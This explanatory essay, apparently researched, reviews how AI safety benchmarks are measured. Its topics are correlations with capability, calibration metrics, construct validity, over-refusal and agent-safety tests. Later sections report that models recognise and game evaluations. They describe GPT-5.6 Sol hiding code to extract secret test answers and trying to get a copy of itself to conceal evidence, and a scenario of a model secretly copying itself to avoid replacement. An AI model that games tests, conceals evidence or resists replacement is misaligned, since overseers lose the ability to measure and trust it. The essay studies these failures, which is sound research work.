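| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

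The four benchmarks at the top correlate with the capability score more strongly than MATH does, even though MATH is one of the tests that go into the score. A developer could improve on all four by training a bigger model. On the other benchmarks, bigger models did no better or did worse. The sycophancy correlation was nearly the same (−65.6%) in base models, which have not been fine-tuned on human preferences, so the obvious explanation, that this fine-tuning teaches models to flatter, seems insufficient.

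Ren and colleagues think these results would have been hard to guess from the benchmarks' names. For example, tests of adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, differ widely in how they correlate with capability. AdvGLUE alters the questions in GLUE with typos, substituted words and irrelevant sentences. Its capability correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the unaltered questions, so the attacks barely separate it from capability. Jailbreak tests also come under adversarial robustness, but they have no positive correlation with capability. For image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally confusing photographs, has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, while resistance to tiny changes that an algorithm calculates for each image has a correlation of −41.8%.

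Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of propensity do not. They warn against relying on this pattern without measuring it, and the results in their appendix support the warning. The deontology (duties) section of ETHICS has a correlation with capability of only 38.8%, compared with 75% for the utilitarianism section.

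The scoring rule can also greatly change how closely a safety score tracks capability. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, truthfulness alone has a 32.8% correlation with capability. If the score also requires answers to be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%, because a model can no longer do well by declining to comment.

BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question, and scores rise with capability on only one of them. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give the answer, so a model that gives one anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions have a −37.3% correlation with capability. The correlation is 76.8% for the disambiguated questions, where the text does give the answer and a model mainly has to read well. BBQ's creators presented the disambiguated questions only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind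 used them as a safety metric for its Gemma models, and take this as a sign that a benchmark's creators can't control how others use it.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) is the clearest example of how a safety metric can end up measuring capability. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two ways and compared each with MMLU accuracy, which they used here instead of the capability score. After they reversed both measures so that higher was better, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

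A little algebra explains the gap. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence *c*, and suppose that a fraction *a* of them are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For this group of answers it is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

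Brier score = E[(*c* − *a*)²] + E[*a*(1 − *a*)].

The first term is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term, which statisticians call refinement, doesn't contain the model's confidence. For a model that is usually right, this term shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises.

In practice, the second term of the Brier score tends to outweigh the first, which measures calibration error. Suppose a weaker model answers 60% of questions correctly and always gives its confidence as 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model answers 95% correctly but always gives its confidence as 85%. Its confidence is off by ten points, yet its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model gets the better score despite its worse calibration.

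This algebra covers only the answer the model chose, but the Brier scores in the study average over all the options in a multiple-choice question. That version follows accuracy even more steadily. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its remaining confidence evenly over the other three options, its Brier score falls from about 0.19 when it guesses at random to zero when it always answers correctly.

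RMS calibration error sometimes correlates with capability more strongly than the headline figure suggests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9%, above Ren and colleagues' 40% cutoff for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they rescaled each model's confidence with a standard correction. After the same correction, the Brier score still correlated with accuracy at 99.2%.

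The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy is nearly fixed. The problem arises when researchers use it to compare different models. Ren and colleagues doubt that an agreement to avoid such comparisons would last. Early studies of how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later studies moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

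### How much a capability correlation can prove

Targeted work may still raise a safety score that correlates highly with capability. If a new method added ten points to every model's score on ETHICS, the correlation would still be 82.2%, because the models would stay in the same order. The correlation describes differences among models that developers have built, so researchers have to test a method to find out whether it can change the score.

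A high correlation with capability also doesn't mean that the property is unimportant. Ren and colleagues argue only that if greater capability will improve a property anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on something else. That argument depends on how well the benchmark measures the property. A model could learn to give perfect answers about right and wrong while behaving as badly as before, and its ETHICS score would reflect only the better answers. In a footnote, adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture how the property could diverge from capability.

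GPQA is a debatable entry in the table for a similar reason. Its creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. A researcher might keep the model fixed and test whether a particular form of supervision helps people get truthful answers from it. The result is the effect of the supervision rather than the model's own accuracy on GPQA, so a correlation between that accuracy and capability can't discredit the experiment. Ren and colleagues have a better case against researchers who report the model's accuracy as progress on oversight.

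A low correlation is weak evidence too. A benchmark that assigned scores by tossing a coin would have a capability correlation of about zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared benchmarks with the same label and found that safety benchmarks agree with each other much less than capability benchmarks do. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and found that most of the benchmarks with low capability correlations also correlate very little with each other. The three jailbreak tests were the exception. So subtracting capability from safety scores doesn't leave a single measure of safety.

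A safety score can track capability even when the correlation between them is strongly negative. WMDP, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and wrong answers count as safe. Its overall correlation with capability among chat models is −88.6%, so a model's capability score predicts its WMDP rank about as well as its rank on an ordinary exam. Squaring the correlation, which removes the sign, shows that capability ranks account for about 78% of the variation in WMDP ranks. For ordinary models, then, WMDP adds little information to the capability score.

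Ren and colleagues classify WMDP as not prone to safetywashing, and they're right about the incentives, because a developer can't improve a model's WMDP score by making the model more capable. WMDP becomes informative when a developer deliberately removes hazardous knowledge from a model and leaves the rest intact, because that model will score much better than its capability predicts. The sign of a safety score's correlation with capability therefore shows whether developers can improve the score through capability alone, while the size of the correlation shows how much the benchmark adds to existing capability measurements.

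A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as most open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high "slope", but don't define slope in their methods. Suppose ten models score between 90.0 and 90.9 on a safety test, in exactly the order of their capability. The correlation is perfect, but no company could advertise a gain of 0.1 points as a breakthrough. nostalgebraist suggested reporting both the correlation and how much scores vary across models. adamk agreed that this was the more natural way to put it. He added that when scores vary little, a targeted safety method will usually stand out even if the correlation is high.

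### Confounding and partial correlation

Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later and may have had more safety training, so a safety score could rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing to it. The same commenter noted that including more models with special safety training could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation with capability.

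Partial correlation is a standard way to deal with a third variable such as release date. It estimates how strongly *x* and *y* go together among models with the same value of *z*:

ρ(*xy*·*z*) = (ρ(*xy*) − ρ(*xz*)ρ(*yz*)) / √((1 − ρ(*xz*)²)(1 − ρ(*yz*)²)).

Suppose capability and a safety score correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with release date at 0.85. The partial correlation between capability and the safety score, controlling for release date, is (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.28. Most of the original correlation would then come from their shared correlation with release date.

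Ren and colleagues did not make this adjustment, but their results for base models help answer the objection. Developers do most of their safety training after pre-training, so base models have had little. Among the base models, capability correlated at 70.3% with ETHICS, 69.7% with TruthfulQA and 80.4% with GPQA. Differences in safety training can't easily explain correlations that large, though better filtering of the training data in later models might explain part of them.

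The objection is stronger for jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues say that using base models generally doesn't change their analysis much, but the correlation with capability for human-written jailbreaks goes from −31.4% in chat models to −79.2% in base models, and the other two jailbreak tests also become strongly negative. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes what the test measures. A base model has never learned to refuse, so when a weak one doesn't provide instructions for a crime, it's because it can't write them.

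adamk's reply to shash42 was broadly in agreement. He said that a correlation is no evidence of a causal or intrinsic connection, that it depends on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and that it may not hold for stronger models or for models with new safety training. He thinks the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even models from the same family. In his view it is a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

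He also hopes that future training methods will tie more safety properties to capability, ideally all of them. This makes the correlation hard to use as a measure of safety progress. If a safety technique worked so well that every developer adopted it, and stronger models benefited most, the relevant benchmark's correlation with capability would rise. A reader who saw only the new figure might dismiss the benchmark as a capability test, even though the correlation rose because safety research had succeeded.

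Partial correlation is also useful for holding capability itself constant. If a safety benchmark correlates at 0.60 with how rarely models misbehave in a separate trial, and both correlate at 0.75 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625), or 0.09. A company choosing between models would learn almost nothing from the safety benchmark beyond what it could learn from the capability score. If both had correlated with capability at only 0.10, the partial correlation would have been 0.60, and the benchmark would have been worth using.

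Wang and colleagues did this kind of analysis on models from 2024 and 2025. They ranked the models on a safety test, a second outcome and capability, and used the capability ranks to predict the other two. They then correlated how far each model ranked above or below its prediction on the two measures. AgentHarm, a test of whether a model acting as an agent carries out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after this adjustment. Models score worse on both tests if they help with harmful requests, so the agreement is not surprising. With 19 models, the estimate was also very imprecise, ranging from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the developers.

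The adjustment is only as good as the measure of capability. Wang and colleagues averaged MMLU and GPQA scores, which test knowledge but not planning or tool use, so some differences in capability may remain after the adjustment. Researchers also apply the labels "safety" and "capability" loosely. Wang and colleagues used GPQA to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues included it among the safety benchmarks they questioned.

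### Evidence from newer models

The 26 chat models in the original study were all open and date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues left out most closed models because they couldn't obtain the probabilities that several benchmarks require. When they added OpenAI's GPT-4o to a reduced analysis with ten capability benchmarks, it scored clearly higher than every open model. It got 100% on one benchmark and more than 90% on three others. Repeating the study with the leading models of 2026 would require harder capability benchmarks, because differences between models on a saturated test are mostly noise, and standardising the scores would magnify that noise.

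Some correlations with capability are also likely to change. Early TruthfulQA scores fell as models got larger, because larger models were better at repeating popular misconceptions. Later models reversed the trend, and by 2024 the correlation with capability was above 80%. adamk and colleagues think the correlation for sycophancy could reverse in the same way.

A correlation across all models might not hold among the best ones. In the invented example, capability correlated with results on test A at ρ = 0.9, yet ranking by capability put the two most capable models, S and T, in the wrong order. The original study compared models whose sizes differed by a factor of 360. A customer or regulator usually wants to compare a few leading models with similar capabilities, and for those a benchmark may be more informative than its high overall correlation suggests.

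Some of the same researchers followed their own advice and built a benchmark meant to separate honesty from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by first putting a model under pressure to make a false statement, then asking it about the same fact several times without pressure to establish what it believes. A model lies if it contradicts its own belief, whether or not that belief is correct. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and at −59.9% with honesty. Altering the models with targeted methods still made them somewhat more honest, so direct work can improve a safety property even when it worsens with scale.

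The negative figure for honesty could partly reflect how MASK scores answers. When a model has no consistent belief about a question, MASK doesn't count its answer as a lie, so the model counts as honest on that question. Smaller models are likely to have fewer consistent beliefs, so this rule could make them look more honest than larger ones.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and concludes that general capability and safety are largely separate. But those ratings are a rough measure of capability. In the 2024 study, ratings from the same site had a correlation of only 62.1% with the capability score.

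Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the choice of models matters. Among other outcomes, they measured whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, this behavior had a correlation of −0.44 with capability, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40 models, and it was 0.07 among the 19 new models alone. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks instead grew stronger, from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, so neither the original figures nor the new ones deserve much confidence.

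Differences between developers were larger. Among the seven developers with at least three models in the set, the developer's identity accounted for about 34% of the variation in blackmail and leaking ranks after adjustment for capability, and about 57% of the variation in jailbreak ranks. This can't establish why the companies differ, because there were so few models from each and the capability measure may miss skill at acting as an agent. But models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA differed considerably in safety, as one would expect if developers' choices matter.

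## Whether safety tests measure what they name

A benchmark that doesn't track capability can still fail to measure safety. A high score on a test of "honesty" might reflect how well a model handles multiple-choice questions, or how readily it detects that it is being tested. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. In psychology, for example, a questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity only if people who score high on it also act more extraverted in ordinary life.

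### Convergent and discriminant checks

Researchers can rarely compare a safety benchmark directly with real-world harm, so they often compare it with other benchmarks. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two such checks: whether tests of the same concept rank people, or models, in a similar order (the convergent check), and whether tests of different concepts agree less (the discriminant check).

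Suppose researchers test both honesty and bias, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers. If the two honesty tests correlate at 0.7, and the multiple-choice tests of honesty and bias correlate at only 0.2, the honesty tests pass both checks. If the figures are swapped, the multiple-choice tests probably measure skill at multiple choice.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues applied these checks to 56 benchmarks, using answers they collected from 53 models. Psychologists normally compare a new test with an established one, but AI researchers have validated few of their benchmarks, if any. Desai's team therefore labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and compared the groups of benchmarks that shared a label. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar, and four more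 because the rankings didn't match those of an earlier study, probably because of differences in how the models formatted their answers.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in much the same order, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Many pairs of refusal tests and many pairs of bias tests had correlations that were near zero or negative. A developer and a critic could therefore cite different bias benchmarks and truthfully report opposite results for the same model.

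Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual questions, using a statistical model that predicts whether an AI model will get a question right based on the question's difficulty and a single number for the AI model's ability. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether the predictions improved when the AI model had a separate ability number for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average improvement for benchmarks with the same label was 0.032 for safety and 0.012 for capability. The difference is in the same direction as in the rankings, but it is small.

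Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because some safety concepts may have many dimensions. Doctors judge a newborn's condition by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. A model might likewise treat job applicants fairly but use stereotypes when it writes stories. Because the correlations are weak, though, one bias benchmark can't stand in for the rest.

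The capability labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" don't mark out separate abilities, since knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as with one another. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also followed capability more closely than other benchmarks with the same label, consistent with Ren and colleagues' findings. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

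### What the format contributes

The way a benchmark poses and scores its questions can affect how models rank more than its subject does. BBQ, the test of social bias, and DecodingTrust, another benchmark, both have sections on gender and on race. Desai and colleagues found that each benchmark's gender section agreed more with its own race section than with the other benchmark's gender section, the opposite of what we would expect if "gender bias" were a single trait.

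They then estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each add to the correlation between two benchmarks, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, three concepts that researchers test in several formats. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model does the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. The analysis covers three concepts, and only refusal concerns safety. If most of the tests graded by a language model are also refusal tests, there is little data for separating the effect of the grader from that of the concept. Even so, the result is a reason to check whether two benchmarks used the same kind of grader before comparing their refusal scores.

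Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. In one of BBQ's ambiguous questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or may just be bad at recognizing when a text doesn't contain the answer. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

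DecodingTrust's fairness test has a different flaw. A model reads a list of facts about a person, including race, sex, age and education, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores well if its predictions are equally favourable across groups. A model that knows more about how unequal incomes are may therefore score worse, which could explain why scores on this test correlated more strongly, though negatively, with knowledge benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

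### Refusal and over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Researchers built benchmarks for it because ordinary refusal tests can't detect a model that is too cautious. In the data from Desai and colleagues, scores on the two kinds of test were strongly negatively correlated, so models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

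Lowering a refusal threshold could produce this pattern. A model might rate the danger of each request from 0 to 100 and refuse anything above 50. At that threshold, suppose it refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. When its developer lowers the threshold to 30, it refuses 98% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Its score for refusing harmful requests has risen by 8 points, although it is no better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

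Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as a rare pair of safety concepts that benchmarks distinguish, and it is true that a model can't do well on both by refusing everything. But a strong inverse correlation also means that one ranking predicts the other, and elsewhere in the study they ignore the sign of a correlation when judging whether two benchmarks measure different things. The two tests may well measure a single trait, readiness to refuse, which raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Developers should still report both, because a gain on one without a loss on the other is evidence of better judgement, while a gain that comes with a loss may only reflect a change in how readily the model refuses.

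### Agent-safety tests that rank models differently

Wang and colleagues compared models on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Scores on the two seemed to trade off among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not among 18 (0.02). In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each safe or unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model is the agent, and it scores well if it makes little progress on harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to mislabel harmless R-Judge records as unsafe.

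To test how easily chance could have produced the first result, they drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation for all 18 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models moved it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. Many comparisons of safety benchmarks use no more models than this.

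The same models were also tested on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent ignores malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Scores for five of the models show how much the results differ across the three benchmarks. All scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | R-Judge (harmless records labelled safe) | InjecAgent (planted instructions resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful tasks left undone) |
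|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

A company that chose a model by its AgentHarm score alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which has the lowest R-Judge score of all 18 models and nearly the lowest on InjecAgent. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a small model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. InjecAgent's scores are also incomplete, because they count only the runs in which a model produced usable output, and for one model that was just 38.7% of runs.

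Wang and colleagues conclude that a buyer can't substitute one agent-safety score for another. The benchmarks test different behaviours, and the researchers don't claim that disagreement makes any of them invalid. AgentHarm does agree with a jailbreak test, which loosely counts as passing a convergent check. An earlier study they cite, with 12 models and four benchmarks, also found little agreement. Both teams tested few models, and Wang's team planned some analyses after seeing earlier results, so it calls all of its findings exploratory.

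### How a model can score well by always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge also shows how a scoring rule can reward a model that makes no judgement at all. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Let π be the proportion of records that really are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its labels are correct exactly as often as records are unsafe, so its precision is π. Therefore

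F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 1.054 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse, with F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all of them had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. If 90% of the records were unsafe, labelling every record unsafe would score 0.947.

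The F1 formula does not directly count harmless records that a model labels correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of harmless records correctly and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B called almost everything unsafe, yet its other published scores imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

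The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. For the same answers from the same models, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU, the exam benchmark, at 0.71, while the success rate on harmless records correlated at only 0.16.

### From a score to actual harm

Even a test that is scored properly may measure something far from the harm that people care about. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe how researchers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the answers to a number. Each step relies on a proxy and can make the result less valid. If a toxicity score falls by half, users don't necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how much harm a point on the scale represents. Only 38% of the benchmarks tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation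 or a social standard, and 68% test single exchanges rather than longer conversations. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indications of a trend.

One remedy they propose is to multiply the rate at which a model fails by how often people make the request in question. On one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of the total. The expected number of failures per 100,000 requests is then

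- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 × 100,000 ≈ 1
- sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 × 100,000 ≈ 900.

(For sexual content, the review gives the equivalent of 120, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) The failure rates differ by a factor of seven and the expected failures by a factor of about 800. One failure with a suicidal user may still be far worse than many of the others, so a full estimate of risk must also include severity.

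A safety estimate can also reflect how many people use a model, as well as how the model responds. In a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet they estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A public health agency could use that figure to decide where to act first, but it gives a parent no reason to prefer either model.

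### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and have the model judge an action or choose what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence of how agents behave. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and memory, and turns its output into actions. Inferring an agent's behaviour from these answers assumes the scaffold makes no important difference.

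One illustration of the gap between a questionnaire and an agent's situation is a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the files, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then says whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office jokes and an email that mentions the replacement in passing. No one would list copying as an option. The agent would have to put the facts together and copy itself through many small steps, each of which might look innocent. It would also see the result of each step and could change its plan, and the scaffold might prompt it to reason at length or supply notes from earlier work.

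Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most direct evidence comes from studies in which the same language model behaved differently in chat and as an agent. Models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out once they had tools, even without a jailbreak. In another study, training on human preferences made a misaligned model appear aligned in conversation but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence they give is less relevant. For example, access to tools greatly raises a model's accuracy on some questions, but that concerns what an agent can do rather than what it tends to do.

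They also point out that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A test must give consistent results to be valid, so this is a problem for questionnaires regardless of the scaffold.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary. A questionnaire might also be useful for comparing models even if they all behave worse as agents, provided their ranking stays the same. Researchers could test this by giving a few dozen models the same scenarios in both forms and correlating the rankings, which would be a standard check of convergent validity. The objection doesn't apply to questionnaires used only to test whether a model can predict people's moral judgements.

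### Models that recognise a test

Even in a realistic agent scenario, a model may realise that it is being tested, which limits how much the realism helps. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort results. The model may behave well because it expects somebody to examine its conduct, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety scores can improve without the models becoming any safer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If its successor misbehaves at the same rates in each case but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. That is a drop of almost half, due entirely to the successor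 being more capable of recognising tests.

Researchers can measure how well models distinguish tests from real use by asking the models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

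The exact figures depend on how researchers question the models. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. All the models, whichever company built them, also tended to take conversations written by Claude for real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects. They regard the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but that holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

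Researchers also measure evaluation awareness by counting how often models mention, in their reasoning or answers, that they might be in a test. The rate can change a great deal during training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite work by Apollo researchers on OpenAI's o3, in which a related habit of reasoning arose from training for capability alone.

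In other settings, measured rates of evaluation awareness are very low. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rate in its tests as extremely low, but treats it as a lower bound because a model can be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it.

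Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what models say with their internal activity. They recorded this activity in six open models on 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction in each model's activity, and they measured how far new prompts lay along it. At the best layer, this measure separated benchmark questions from real conversations in every model, with a score above 0.7 on the scale Li's team used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being evaluated. The internal measure hardly predicted which answers would contain one, and for most of the models it did no better than a random direction.

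The internal measure may partly reflect style, because benchmark questions read differently from ordinary chat even if a model concludes nothing from the difference. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" end, it more often mentioned being tested, so the direction has something to do with awareness. A safety team that only searches a model's written reasoning for words like "test" will probably miss most of that awareness.

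The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on what they did next. It also cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Both findings could hold if models' statements are a poor sign of their awareness, as the work by Heidari's team suggests. Unspoken recognition of a test could then affect behaviour even if remarks about it make little difference.

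Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable. Bengio and colleagues write that testing before release has become harder, partly because models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use and increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests.

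### When cheating decides the capability score

When a model cheats on tests, it is hard to measure even its capability without first making a judgement about safety. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

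METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as much. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on five and failing one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, as it does under METR's usual rule, 90% if cheating counts as success, and 80% if the five cheated tasks are excluded. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so tasks of this length would lie beyond the model's horizon under METR's usual rule and within it under the other two.

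When a model steals an answer, either way of scoring the task can distort the estimate of its capability. Scoring it as a failure understates that capability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with software engineering it never did, though finding the exploit took a skill that could itself be dangerous. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate, which counts cheating as success, would put it far ahead of both and far past 16 hours, the longest estimate METR trusts its tasks to support.

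METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on results OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in capabilities. METR thinks the cheating rate depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions as well as on the model, so another evaluator could have arrived at a different horizon with the same model and tasks.

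METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if testers and OpenAI's own monitoring could catch cheating and concealment this easily, they would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. In METR's view, outsiders who test a model shortly before release can't tell whether it has become better behaved or better at avoiding detection without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

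## How to judge a safety method, and when it also raises capability

Finished models differ in size, age, data and many other training decisions, so comparing them can't show which difference made one safer than another. To find out what a single method contributes, a researcher has to apply it to one copy of a model and compare the result with a copy that didn't receive it.

### Testing a method on one model

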